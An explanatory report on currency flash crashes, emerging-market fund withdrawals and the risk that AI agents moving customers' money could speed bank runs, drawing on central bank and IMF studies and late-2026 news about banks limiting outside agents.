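In the rand's flash crash on 11 January 2016, the dollar rose from about 16.3 rand to 17.92, then fell back to 16.66 by late afternoon, according to *Rand Has Flash Crash as China’s Woes Trigger Drop* (Zachariahs and Liau, 2016). A South African importer buying $10 million would have paid 163 million rand before the crash, 179 million at the worst moment and 167 million that afternoon. The worst moment came just after midnight, when few importers buy dollars, so most would have faced only the smaller increase.

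A sudden currency fall can cost an importer money even if it doesn't trade during the fall. Suppose an importer had used a barrier option to secure the right to buy $10 million at 16.50 rand per dollar until the end of the month. The option was cheaper because it would be cancelled if the dollar ever reached 17.50 rand. The midnight fall would have cancelled it within minutes. A week later, with the dollar at 16.87 rand, the importer would have had to pay 3.7 million rand more than under the option. The BIS worries that flash events could make businesses reluctant to protect themselves against exchange-rate changes, because a price that lasts for seconds can determine what a contract is worth.

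Local banks are exposed if they owe dollars and have lent in their own currency. A debt of $1 billion would have risen from 16.3 billion to 17.9 billion rand for a few minutes, and would have stood at 16.7 billion by the afternoon. South Africa as a whole was less exposed than such a bank. When the rand fell sharply in December 2015, the foreign assets of its banks and central bank together rose by more than their foreign debts, according to the South African Reserve Bank's *Quarterly Bulletin March 2016* (2016). Only 11.3% of the government's debt was in foreign currency, according to *International financial market developments* by Mminele (2016), then a deputy governor of the central bank. The same fall would do more damage in a country whose banks or government had borrowed heavily in dollars.

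The central bank's main problem is inflation. Mminele explained that consumers notice a weaker rand first in petrol prices and later in the prices of other imports. At the end of January 2016 the Reserve Bank raised its interest rate from 6.25% to 6.75%, partly because of the weaker rand and partly because a drought was pushing up food prices. Banks then raised their main lending rate to 10.25%, so South African borrowers bore some of the cost. The midnight fall probably had little to do with the Reserve Bank's decision. By the end of the afternoon on 11 January the rand was down only about 2%, whereas it had lost more than 11% against the dollar in each of the previous two quarters.

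### The rand, 11 January 2016

Chinese markets were in turmoil, and American shares had dropped before the weekend. Tokyo was on holiday when trading resumed. Some traders had expected China to loosen its rules on bank reserves over the weekend, but it did not, according to City Index's *EM Rundown The biZARre collapse in South Africa's rand*. The BIS's contacts traced the first selling to Asian households cutting their carry trades in the rand.

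The selling is known to have been automatic. Brokers closed households' positions, stop-loss orders took effect, and dealers sold rand to hedge barrier options. It is less clear how many market-making programs stopped quoting, because the BIS did not publish a second-by-second record like the one for sterling.

The BIS estimated that the rand fell about 8% in ten minutes, starting at 12:10 am in Johannesburg, while news reports put the fall at up to 9%. The rand recovered three-quarters of the loss within four hours, whereas the pound, in its own later fall, recovered the same proportion in about 12 minutes. At noon in Johannesburg the dollar cost 16.51 rand, according to Sharecast News' *South Africa's Zuma says sacking of minister not behind crash in rand* (2016), and by 5:16 pm it cost 16.66. The rand's second decline happened during full trading hours, so it probably reflected real worries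 about China and South Africa.

Japanese households were probably the main losers. Analysts at Macquarie Bank said stop-loss orders and brokers' demands for cash had caused "mass capitulation" by these investors.

The rival explanation for the January crash is political. In December 2015 President Jacob Zuma dismissed the finance minister, and the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's warned that it might downgrade South Africa's debt. Zuma denied that the dismissal caused the crash, but Mminele (2016), in *Key financial market developments in South Africa*, blamed such local factors for part of the rand's weakness. Mminele reported that the rand fell 37% against the dollar between June 2015 and mid-January 2016, while an index of emerging-market currencies fell 14%. Politics can explain why investors were nervous, but not why the rand fell 8% in ten minutes in the middle of the night. Mminele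 gave the rand's low as 16.87 to the dollar on 18 January. This omits the midnight price of 17.92, probably because the figure comes from daily closing prices.

### The yen, 3 January 2019

After American share trading had closed, Apple cut its sales forecast, partly because of a slowdown in China. For about an hour, currencies moved in an orderly way. The yen rose a little and the Turkish lira fell. Then, with no further news, the yen jumped by 3% against the dollar in about 30 seconds.

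According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019), Japanese households had bet against the yen by holding US dollars, Australian dollars, rand and lira. As the yen rose, brokers probably began to close these positions automatically. Some market-making programs switch off in unusual conditions, and trend-following programs may have bought more yen. The bid-ask spread on a US dollar widened from about 0.02 yen to between 1 and 3 yen, roughly 1–3% of the dollar's value.

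The Australian dollar fell 3% against the American dollar within the next two minutes or so, to its lowest price in ten years. It and the yen reversed about half their moves within minutes and more over the next hour. The lira and the rand were similarly exposed, because brokers closing Japanese households' positions would have sold both currencies. The Reserve Bank of Australia gave no figures for how far either fell, so the cost to Turkish and South African importers is unknown.

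The losses fell most clearly on the households whose brokers sold for them. The main competing explanation for the fall is its timing. Japan was on holiday, and many traders elsewhere were still away after New Year. American and Japanese share and bond markets were shut, so investors could react to Apple's news almost only by trading currencies. The fall in the Australian dollar seems to have ended when people at banks and investment firms chose to buy, and the market-making programs probably started quoting again afterwards.

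### The carry-trade unwind of August 2024

In the summer of 2024 the Bank of Japan raised its interest rate, and on 2 August American employment figures were slightly disappointing. The yen rose, and carry traders who had borrowed in yen faced losses. Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) describe what followed in *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*. (Aquilina also worked on the London study of sniping.)

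Most of the automatic pressure came from borrowing rules, not price quotes. Lenders and clearing houses (firms that stand between the two sides of a trade) demanded more cash as prices swung. One Japanese clearing house raised its required deposit by 60–80% for bets that share prices would rise. Funds that follow price trends had probably switched to buying yen in July, which added to the pressure.

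Carry traders had borrowed roughly ¥40 trillion ($250 billion) by the middle estimate, though nobody knows the exact total. Bets against the yen on futures exchanges, which are publicly reported, came to only about $14 billion. A separate BIS analysis, *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024), found that hedge funds had become increasingly exposed to the markets at the centre of the turbulence.

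Between 1 and 5 August the Mexican peso fell the most among high-interest currencies, followed by the Brazilian real and the South African rand. The falls built up over several days, so a Mexican importer had time to react but could not count on the peso to recover within the hour. Trading stayed orderly, and the currency moves were not unusually large compared with earlier carry-trade collapses. The worst single-day loss was in Japanese shares, which fell by 12% on 5 August and recovered most of that loss within the week. Investors who had borrowed to bet on calm markets lost the most, including some who had to sell cryptocurrencies to raise cash.

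Some of the fall in the peso and the real was a reasonable response to news, since higher Japanese interest rates make yen carry trades less profitable. But Aquilina and colleagues found that the reaction to the American figures was out of proportion, and attributed the excess to borrowing and thin August trading.

### How much of this automation caused

The table gives a rough judgement of what caused each fall, based on the official accounts. Nobody has measured these shares.

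| Episode | News | Thin hours | Borrowing and standing orders | Programs that stopped quoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand, January 2016 | Some | Large | Large | Unclear, probably some |
| Pound, October 2016 | Little | Large | Large | Large after the first seconds |
| Yen, January 2019 | Little | Large | Large | Some |
| Peso and others, August 2024 | Large | Some | Large | Little |

The August 2024 episode involved very large carry trades but no flash event, so borrowing can push a currency down without a collapse within minutes. The three sudden falls all happened late at night or early in the morning, when few market-makers were available to replace those that withdrew.

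The sterling data give the best estimate of how much thin trading hours contribute. Bank of England staff compared spreads with price swings over the preceding days. A given increase in volatility widened spreads about seven times as much around midnight as in the daytime, though the estimate is imprecise. Thin trading can account for the spreads during the first minute of the crash, but not for how much they widened afterwards. Central Banking's *BoE paper scrutinises 2016 sterling flash crash* reported that a subsequent Bank of England staff paper also found the later price drops abnormal. The extra damage probably came from firms withdrawing, though it is hard to separate the effects of their programs from those of their staff.

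Sudden currency falls predate automated trading. The BIS notes that prices also jumped and dealers withdrew when people traded by telephone. In March 2020, when the pandemic made currencies more volatile than they had been for years, traders used execution algorithms more, apparently without harm. Rich countries' currencies are vulnerable too. The New Zealand dollar fell by about 10% against the yen in two minutes in August 2015 and recovered within 35 minutes.

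Investigators also see only part of the market. The two venues in the sterling study each handle about 5–10% of normal trading in the pound. Dealers increasingly match customers' orders within their own systems, which has reduced the visible share of spot trading, according to BIS's *FX trade execution*.

No authority appears to have examined AI agents as a cause of a currency fall in 2025 or 2026. Currency trading rose sharply in April 2025, but BIS's *Shifting currents in FX and interest rate derivatives* (2025) attributes this to investors protecting themselves against a falling dollar and volatile interest rates. Agents that bought after a groundless fall could help when few others are trading, but if they had the same loss limits as today's programs, they would stop trading when those programs did. A household that used an agent to manage its carry trade would gain little protection,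 because the broker would still close the position once losses reached the broker's limit.

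## Fund withdrawals from emerging markets

When investment funds pull out of a country, the selling can last for weeks and prices may take months to recover, whereas the rand's midnight fall in January 2016 mostly reversed within hours. The cause often lies abroad. Savers want their money back, or a rule requires many funds to sell together, and the country whose bonds they sell may have done nothing to provoke it. The evidence comes from the records of thousands of funds and from two episodes, in 2013 and 2020. AI agents were not involved in either episode, but many funds follow the same published rules, which makes them the closest measured case to many agents sharing one model.

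### From a saver in Europe to a bond in Bangkok

In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that foreigners had bought almost $4 trillion of emerging-market shares and bonds since 2000. Investors other than banks, such as investment funds and insurers, now hold about 80% of the debt securities that foreigners own in these countries, twice their share two decades ago. Their money has helped governments and companies borrow for longer and at lower cost.

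Suppose a global bond fund worth $10 billion keeps 5% of its money, or $500 million, in Thai government bonds. A war breaks out on another continent, and nervous savers in Europe withdraw a tenth of the fund's money. If the fund sells a tenth of everything it owns, it sells $50 million of Thai bonds, although nothing has happened in Thailand. Exchanging the proceeds for dollars then weakens the baht. If the bonds and the baht both fall by 5%, the fund's remaining Thai bonds are worth almost 10% less in dollars. Savers who see that loss may withdraw their money too.

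Many mutual funds let savers withdraw on any day but hold bonds that take longer to sell at a good price. Hedge funds that have borrowed may also have to sell quickly to meet their lenders' demands for cash.

### A month's selling in a day

The damage depends on how quickly the funds sell. In a hypothetical example, foreign funds want to sell $1 billion of one country's bonds. Local pension funds and banks will buy $50 million a day at the going price. Each further $100 million sold on the same day lowers the price by 1%, and the price recovers overnight.

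If the funds spread the sale over T days, they sell x = 1,000/T − 50 million dollars a day more than the market absorbs easily. The price ends each day x/100 percent lower, and the funds lose half of that, on average, on the extra bonds. Their total loss in millions of dollars is

T × x² / 20,000.

| Days taken to sell $1 billion | Sales per day | Fall in price by the end of each day | Total loss to the sellers |
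|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50 million | 0% | $0 |
| 10 | $100 million | 0.5% | $1.3 million |
| 5 | $200 million | 1.5% | $5.6 million |
| 2 | $500 million | 4.5% | $20.3 million |
| 1 | $1 billion | 9.5% | $45.1 million |

Fund managers may sell even when the price will later recover, because they don't know that it will, and those who have to pay departing savers can't wait for a recovery.

The government and local banks can lose as well. If the government had planned to issue $500 million of ten-year bonds on the day of the one-day sale, the 9.5% fall in price would raise the yield by about 1.4 percentage points, and the government would pay roughly $7 million more in interest a year for ten years. A local bank holding $1 billion of the same bonds would have a paper loss of $95 million that evening. A government that can postpone issuing its bonds avoids the extra interest, but one that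 must repay old debts that week may have to accept the lower price. Real prices also recover more slowly than in this example, especially if the fall forces others to sell.

### Exchange-traded funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds shares or bonds, usually chosen to match an index, and its own shares trade on an exchange all day. Investors in an ordinary mutual fund instead sell their shares back to the fund at a price it sets once a day.

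When many people in New York sell an ETF that holds Thai shares, its price drops below the value of those shares. Large financial institutions then buy the cheap ETF shares, exchange them with the fund for the Thai shares, and sell those at a profit. Selling in New York therefore leads to selling in Bangkok, even if no fund manager decides to withdraw from Thailand.

Converse, Levy-Yeyati and Williams (2023), in *How ETFs Amplify the Global Financial Cycle in Emerging Markets*, measured how much this matters. A 2020 draft by Converse and colleagues describes the method. They collected monthly records of money entering and leaving 12,852 mutual funds and 2,525 ETFs between 1997 and 2017. For the funds that specialise in emerging markets, they estimated

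flow = βG + γ(G × E) + other factors,

where the flow is a share of the fund's assets, G is the change in an index of financial stress based mostly on American markets, and E is 1 for an ETF and 0 for a mutual fund. A mutual fund's flows react to stress by β and an ETF's by β + γ. The ETF reaction was about 2.5 times as large for funds that hold shares and 2.25 times as large for funds that hold bonds.

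Fund companies might create ETFs mainly for volatile countries, which would produce the same pattern. Converse and colleagues therefore also compared ETFs with mutual funds that invested in the same group of countries in the same month. The gap shrank slightly but remained.

ETF investors also responded less to local economic conditions. Mutual funds that hold emerging-market shares took in more money when local industrial production grew, but ETFs showed no reliable response, even those that invest in a single country. Low fees and index-tracking did not explain the difference, so Converse and colleagues concluded that easy trading attracts a different kind of investor. The published version of their paper links ETFs' greater sensitivity to global financial conditions to investors with shorter trading horizons.

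Across 43 emerging markets, foreign purchases of shares reacted more to global stress where ETFs owned a larger share of the market. Where the ETF share was one standard deviation higher, foreign purchases reacted about 2.9 times as strongly and share prices about 1.2 times as strongly. Financially open countries attract more ETFs and are more exposed to global shocks anyway, but the result held when the researchers controlled for openness.

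The IMF reached a similar conclusion in 2026 from the holdings of about 7,000 institutional investors and 4,000 mutual funds. When the VIX, a measure of expected swings in American share prices, rose by 7 points, foreign ETFs cut their emerging-market holdings more than foreign mutual funds did. Index-tracking funds also cut more than actively managed ones. The IMF measured what funds sold, while Converse and colleagues measured the money savers withdrew, which may explain why this result seems to contradict theirs. An active manager can pay departing savers from cash, while a fund that copies an index has little choice but to sell.

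### Funds that follow an index

An index gives each country a weight, usually based on the size of its market. Suppose funds with $200 billion track a bond index in which one country has a weight of 5%. If the company that runs the index cuts the weight to 4%, the funds sell $2 billion of that country's bonds, mostly around the day of the change. Local buyers who take $50 million a day would need 40 trading days to absorb them. Funds that track an index also buy a country's bonds when it joins.

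Raddatz, Schmukler and Williams (2017), in *International Asset Allocations and Capital Flows*, compared the monthly weights in well-known indexes with the holdings of mutual funds between 1996 and 2012. On average, the indexes explained about 70% of how funds divided their money between countries, and they significantly influenced even managers who were free to choose for themselves. A strong economy might lead investors to hold more of a country and also raise its weight in an index, so Raddatz and colleagues used countries that belong to several indexes, as well as events that changed the indexes. News about a country is the same for every fund, so if funds that follow different indexes trade it differently, the index is the likely reason.

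In a 2013 draft, Raddatz and colleagues called indexes a "coordinating mechanism" that makes funds' investments follow the market up and down. A country's weight in an index rises and falls with its share prices, and so does its portion of any new money.

Thousands of managers hold similar portfolios without coordinating because they refer to the same index weights. Agents built on one model could end up with similar portfolios in the same way. Index companies publish their rules and usually announce changes weeks ahead, so dealers can prepare for the resulting sales, but nobody can look up in advance how a language model will respond to a headline.

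### The taper tantrum of 2013

By 2013 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was buying $85 billion of bonds a month to hold down interest rates. On 22 May its chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the Fed might start to reduce, or taper, these purchases. By early September the yield on ten-year American government bonds had risen from about 2% to 3%, which made riskier bonds elsewhere less attractive.

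In June alone, investors took $38 billion out of emerging-market funds, or 2.8% of the funds' assets, according to Converse and colleagues. ETFs accounted for $11.5 billion of this, or 30%, although they held only 20% of such funds' assets even four years later. Converse and colleagues attribute about $26.3 billion of the outflow to the rise in global financial stress. If ETF investors had been no more sensitive to that stress than mutual fund investors, the figure would have been $20.8 billion, so their greater sensitivity added about $5.5 billion, or 15% of the total outflow. In this calculation, global stress does not explain the remaining outflow of almost $12 billion, some of which may reflect investors' views of particular countries.

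Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey suffered so badly that Morgan Stanley analysts named them the "Fragile Five" that August. The Indian rupee lost about a fifth of its value against the dollar in just over three months, and the Brazilian real lost about a sixth. All five countries were spending more abroad than they earned there and relied on foreign investors to cover the gap. India's gap was a record of almost 5% of its national income in the year before the announcement. Countries in this position need new foreign money every month, so they can get into difficulty even if investors only stop adding to their holdings.

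Eichengreen and Gupta (2015), in *Tapering Talk*, found only partial support for the view that the Federal Reserve caused the shock but each country's own policies determined how much it suffered. Countries whose external deficits had widened during the years of cheap money did suffer more. But low public debt, large reserves of foreign currency and fast growth gave little protection. Countries with bigger financial markets came under more pressure, probably because investors found it easiest to sell there.

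The pressure eased in September, when the Federal Reserve surprised investors by continuing its purchases at the same rate. India's central bank had also offered local banks cheap terms for bringing in dollars, mainly deposits from Indians living abroad, which raised more than $30 billion by the end of November. Turkey's central bank more than doubled its main interest rate to defend the lira in January 2014, after the Federal Reserve had begun to taper, so people in Turkey who borrowed in lira paid part of the cost.

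### March 2020

Money left faster when the pandemic spread in March 2020. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks and other financial firms, estimated that foreigners withdrew about $83 billion from emerging-market shares and bonds that month, the most it had ever recorded. This figure covers more investors than the $38 billion for June 2013, so comparing the two overstates the difference. The Brazilian real, the Mexican peso and the South African rand each lost roughly a fifth of their value against the dollar in the first three months of the year.

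Separating the foreign shock from local weaknesses is harder for the pandemic than for 2013. The pandemic reached every country, and lower oil prices and the loss of tourists directly hurt some economies. An investor who sold the bonds of a country that depended on tourism might have been responding sensibly to that damage.

The IMF avoided part of this problem by comparing bonds from the same government in the same currency, which are backed by the same public finances. After 6 March 2020, bonds in which "flighty" foreigners had larger holdings fell more in price than similar bonds with steadier owners. The IMF defines flighty investors as the fifth of foreign investors whose holdings react most to rises in the VIX, mainly hedge funds and mutual funds. The comparison is good evidence that who owns a bond affects its price in a crisis, apart from anything the country has done.

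Investors sold South African bonds because of an index rule as well as the panic. The rating agency Moody's lowered the country's debt to below investment grade on 27 March, as Standard & Poor's had done for its rand debt in 2017. A major index of government bonds excluded countries that both agencies rated below investment grade, so funds that copied the index had to sell their South African bonds. The country's public finances gave Moody's good reasons for the downgrade, but the index rule turned a gradual decline into forced sales on a set date. The index company postponed its March changes because markets were in such disorder, and South Africa left the index a month later.

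The withdrawals slowed after the Federal Reserve promised on 23 March to buy as many American bonds as necessary. Four days earlier it had agreed to lend dollars to more foreign central banks, including those of Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. Several emerging-market central banks, including South Africa's, bought their own governments' bonds when few others would. In April foreigners started buying emerging-market bonds again. The rescue depended heavily on a decision the Federal Reserve took mainly to help the American economy, and the Federal Reserve did not offer these dollar loans to South Africa or Turkey.

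### Why some countries lose more

The IMF used about two decades of data to estimate how a 7-point rise in the VIX, about as large as the one in early 2022, affects foreign investment in bonds. Since the 2008 financial crisis, such a rise has typically cut investment in emerging-market bonds by about 1% of national income in a quarter, while investment in rich countries' bonds has hardly changed. The effect is small when the VIX is below its average of about 20 and grows quickly above that, so a calm decade is a poor guide to how investors will behave in a crisis.

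The IMF found larger withdrawals from countries with weaker institutions, smaller reserves or higher public debt. This supports the argument that domestic fundamentals matter, and it fits the Fragile Five better than the well-run countries in Eichengreen and Gupta's study. Both findings may be right, because investors may spend the first weeks selling whatever is easiest to sell and choose more carefully later.

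Weak countries also attract less patient investors, which makes it hard to tell whether the country or its investors cause the damage. The IMF addressed this by comparing countries with similar finances and accounting for differences between them that do not change over time. Governments have long cared about who holds their debt. The IMF cites research on British laws of 1877 and 1900 that encouraged long-term savers to buy colonial bonds, partly to keep bond prices steady.

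Foreign pension funds and insurers, which do not face daily withdrawals, barely changed their emerging-market holdings on average when the VIX rose. Hedge funds cut theirs the most. Flighty investors own only about 1% of emerging-market bonds on average, though as much as 14% in some countries. In times of stress, an extra percentage point of ownership by these investors reduced the value of new government bonds sold abroad by 28% and of new company bonds by 45%. It also added about 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate on new government bonds and 1.2 points to the rate on company bonds.

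Governments made up some of the difference by borrowing at home. Companies could not, so they cut their debts and their investment. The IMF also found that, in the worst tenth of outcomes for economic growth, a 7-point rise in the VIX lowered the next quarter's annualized growth by an extra 6 percentage points in countries that relied more on investors who tend to withdraw quickly. That is about 1.5% of a quarter's output. Some of this loss falls on workers and small firms that have never dealt with a foreign fund.

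### What agents might change

Nobody has measured how AI agents would affect these withdrawals, so any answer is an inference from how funds have behaved. The clearest change would be faster selling, because an agent would not have to wait for a monthly committee. In the invented example, shortening the sale from twenty days to two raises the sellers' loss from nothing to $20 million. The potential buyers, local pension funds and banks, might still need weeks to decide.

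Savers could use agents too. Converse and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of ETFs to the kind of people who own them, and an agent that checks its owner's savings every hour might make a patient mutual fund investor behave more like an ETF trader. If everyone in emerging-market funds had reacted like ETF investors in June 2013, global stress would have driven out about $47–52 billion instead of $26 billion. This calculation multiplies the $20.8 billion estimate by the 2.25 and 2.5 ratios, and it assumes that agents make people trade more often, which their owners may not want.

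Thousands of agents could also read the news in a similar way and take one sentence from the Federal Reserve as a reason to hold less in emerging markets generally, as ETF investors appear to do now. But ETF investors probably ignore local conditions partly because following 40 economies takes too much time, and an agent can read 40 national budgets in a few minutes. If agents used that ability, a country with sound finances might keep its investors while a weak one lost them sooner. Agents would act on the finances they could read about, so countries that publish little might suffer.

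With agents, a wider range of investors might react at once. Pension funds and insurers steady these markets today, probably in part because they decide slowly but mostly because they have long-term obligations, which agents would not change. An agent investing for a fund with no savers to repay could hold its bonds through a crisis or buy more. The experiments in which language models resisted following the crowd give some reason to hope for this. A hedge fund's agent, however, would still have to sell if lenders demanded cash.

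### Emerging markets in late 2026

Most recently, the war in the Middle East reversed investment by foreign funds in several emerging markets, BusinessDay reported. According to Hedgeweek's *IMF flags emerging markets vulnerability to hedge fund flows*, the Egyptian pound fell by nearly 15% as investors withdrew about $8 billion from the country's debt, and Turkey's gold reserves shrank as its central bank supported the lira.

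Emerging-market governments now pay higher yields, but the gap between their yields and those of rich countries is still fairly small, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), an IMF blog post summarising the *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (IMF, 2026). Investors are therefore charging little extra for the risk, while recent shocks have used up part of these countries' reserves and other defences. The gap could widen quickly if investors reassessed the risk.

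*IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后歆桐, 2026) says the IMF's report suggested that higher long-term yields in rich countries may have caused some of the rise in emerging-market yields. The IMF also warned that some of the poorest borrowers on international markets were relying more on opaque loans, which could make it harder for them to sell bonds later. China Daily's *Emerging markets face debt woes* (2026) reported that the head of the IMF made a similar point about the cost of servicing debt.

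Hedge funds, the investors most likely to leave, have also grown. Their total assets, including those bought with borrowed money, rose from $3.9 trillion in 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026, according to *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (Peck, 2026). Most of that money is probably in rich countries, but a loss there can force a fund to sell elsewhere. In ordinary times, hedge funds often buy what others want to sell, but in a shock they may cut similar holdings together, according to *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds* (Nordqvist, 2026).

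Vamvakidis and Wu list a fall in AI-related shares among the main risks to markets. Countries with no AI industry could lose foreign money in such a fall if funds sold their bonds to cover losses on American technology companies. Vamvakidis and Wu advise emerging economies to rebuild their defences while they can still borrow on easy terms.

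## Banks whose depositors and payers use agents

Banks can promise to repay every deposit in full only because most customers leave their money where it is. An AI agent that compares interest rates, reads news about the bank and moves its owner's money would remove much of that inertia, whether or not the bank uses agents itself. When foreign funds sell a country's bonds, the falling price persuades some of them to wait. Depositors have no such reason to wait, because the bank repays them in full until its money runs out.

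The measured evidence comes from American customers who used websites and phone apps, not agents, up to 2023. The evidence on agents consists of reports by banks and journalists from autumn 2026, when customers' agents began to appear in bank accounts.

### Why deposits stay put

American current accounts pay an average of about 0.1% a year, while some online banks and investment platforms pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). A household that keeps $10,000 in a current account rather than at 4% elsewhere gives up about $390 a year. Some customers stay because they value a nearby branch or the bank's other services, and others because looking for something better is too much trouble. An agent could find a better account and move the money for the second group, but it would not change the value of the branch to the first.

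JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion of deposits that pay no interest (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profits.

Customers can take most of their money out of a bank without closing their accounts. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes agents that would move idle cash to a better-paying account and bring it back in time for bills. A customer who receives $4,000 on the first of each month and spends it evenly over 30 days has an average balance of $2,000. If an agent keeps only one day's spending in the account, the average falls to about $130. The customer earns an extra $75 a year, and the bank loses more than nine-tenths of the funding it got from the account.

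Companies' agents could also delay payments. If they held every payment to a supplier until the deadline, money the supplier's bank expected in the morning would arrive in the evening. The bank would still have to make its customers' payments during the day, so it would need more cash. Nobody has measured this effect.

Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September 2026 that agents moving deposits to earn more interest could cause a kind of bank run and deprive banks of cheap money for lending. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, considers the fear overblown because better rates have long been available and customers can switch online quickly. But customers may stay mainly because they don't think to switch, rather than because switching takes a few minutes. Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund launched in 2013, was easy to reach from a payment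 app, and by 2017 users had moved $268 billion of idle cash into it. Their incentive to move was unusually strong because Chinese authorities limited the interest that banks could pay when the fund began.

### Two a day or twenty in a day

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and holds 15 in cash and 93 in loans and bonds. The difference of 8 is its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses.

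If depositors withdraw 2 a day, the cash lasts seven days. In that week the bank can borrow against its loans, look for buyers for its bonds or offer savers a better rate. After ten days it has paid out 20 and needed only 5 from other sources.

If depositors withdraw the same 20 in one day, the bank has to find the 5 by the evening. If the only buyers at such short notice pay 80% of what the bonds and loans are worth, the bank must sell assets worth 6.25 to raise 5, and it loses 1.25. If the withdrawals continue at that pace, the losses soon exceed its capital.

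| | Deposits | Cash | Loans and bonds | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 15 | 93 | 8 |
| After one day | 80 | 0 | 86.75 | 6.75 |
| After two days | 60 | 0 | 61.75 | 1.75 |
| After three days | 40 | 0 | 36.75 | −3.25 |

After three days, the bank owes 40 but has less than 37. The depositors who were slowest to withdraw bear the loss unless insurance covers them, and they would probably include customers without agents.

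The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) also argues that a bank has time to look for other funding during a slow outflow but can fail before finding it during a fast one. A central bank loan on the first afternoon would have prevented all the losses in the example. To borrow that quickly, a bank must be able to pledge bonds or loans as collateral within hours.

### Silicon Valley Bank

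On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mainly technology start-ups, announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. A few venture capital funds had invested in many of these start-ups, and fund managers advised the start-ups to move their money.

Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits. The bank tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve but could not transfer enough bonds to it in time. The Federal Reserve's review later found that customers had requested another $100 billion for the next day. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

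Runs in 2008 were much slower. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost about $17 billion, or roughly 9% of its deposits, in the ten days before regulators closed it. That is about 1% a day, whereas Silicon Valley Bank lost 25% in one day and expected to lose another 60% the next.

The Bloomberg editorial *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) notes that social media and digital banking were only part of the reason for this speed. More than nine-tenths of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, and its customers took advice from the same few investors. Many would have run with older technology too, though not by the following evening. The people who moved the money decided for themselves and used ordinary websites and phones. Agents could shorten the time between reading the news and ordering a withdrawal, but that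 time was already short in 2023.

### What phone apps did to deposits

Money also leaves sound banks over months when interest rates rise. In *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, Koont, Santos and Zingales (2024) call this a walk rather than a run, and they measured whether digital banking speeds it up. An earlier version of the study covered 4,000 American banks from 2010 to 2022, according to Chicago Booth. More than half of the banks had introduced an app, but many apps were clumsy and had few users, so the researchers estimated each app's use from its number of app store reviews, as they explained on ProMarket.

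A rise of 4.25 percentage points in the Federal Reserve's interest rate, about as large as the one in 2022, lowers deposit growth by an estimated 7.2% at banks without digital services and 10.6% to 16.6% at digital banks, depending on how "digital" is defined.

Banks with good apps may differ from others in other ways too, so Koont and colleagues also compared branches of the same bank in different counties. Digital banks lost more deposits in counties where more people used the internet, but banks without digital services did not.

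Poor technology gave some banks protection, because customers found it harder to leave a bank that had no app. An agent could end that protection by filling in forms on the bank's old website or telephoning the bank for the customer. Some agents have already contacted bank call centres, according to an Axios report cited in EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

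Koont and colleagues found larger outflows of deposits in counties with more digital banks. This suggests that apps made savers more likely to move their money, and did not just gather already restless savers at digital banks. If apps had only gathered them, the other banks would have become safer, and the total leaving a county's banks would not depend on how many of them were digital. To rule out the possibility that digital banks had chosen counties full of restless savers, the researchers relied on which banks were already there in 2009, before mobile banking spread.

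Banks can keep their depositors by paying higher interest. Koont and colleagues cite research on 17 American banks that operate mostly or entirely online and hold about 5% of all deposits. These banks raised their rates much more than traditional banks did and lost no deposits. Banks with both branches and apps passed on 24% to 31% of each rate rise to savers, compared with 23% at banks without apps. Customers who never opened the app presumably received the better rate too.

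Paying savers more, however, weakens a bank's protection against rising interest rates. When rates rise, a bank's old loans and bonds lose value because new ones pay more. Deposits that still pay almost nothing make up for this because replacing them would be expensive. Koont and colleagues estimate that at a bank without digital services, each rate rise makes the deposits more valuable as long as the Federal Reserve's rate is below 10%. At a digital bank, this stops somewhere between 4.35% and 7%, depending on how cheaply the bank can run its accounts. Above that level, further rises reduce the value of the deposits as well as the loans. If agents made savers even more sensitive to interest rates, the level would probably be lower.

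### What agents can do with an account in late 2026

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. *"You don't want rogue agents"* (Hong, 2026) reports that users can connect Muse to their bank accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, and that it can then see their balances, transactions and investments. This connection is read-only, but customers can also give an agent their password, which lets it do almost anything they could do themselves.

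In a single week in October, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was turning Muse away dozens of times a week (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Other firms give agents more freedom. Robinhood, another American broker, offers agent accounts that have a kill switch and leaves the risk with the customer (American Banker, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Ant International, a payments company, has introduced a business account that agents can operate (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts*, 2026).

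| Firm | What an outside agent may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Read data that the customer shares through an approved link | Log in as the customer |
| Citigroup | Read data through certain approved links | Log in or make transactions |
| Bank of America | Read balances through an approved link | Send money out without a person's approval |
| Charles Schwab (planned) | Read balances and investment research | Transfer money |
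| Scalable Capital (Germany) | Place trades that the user approves | Make payments or withdrawals |
| Robinhood | Use money in a separate account, within limits | Reach the customer's other money |
| Ant International | Move a business's money within set permissions | Go beyond those permissions |

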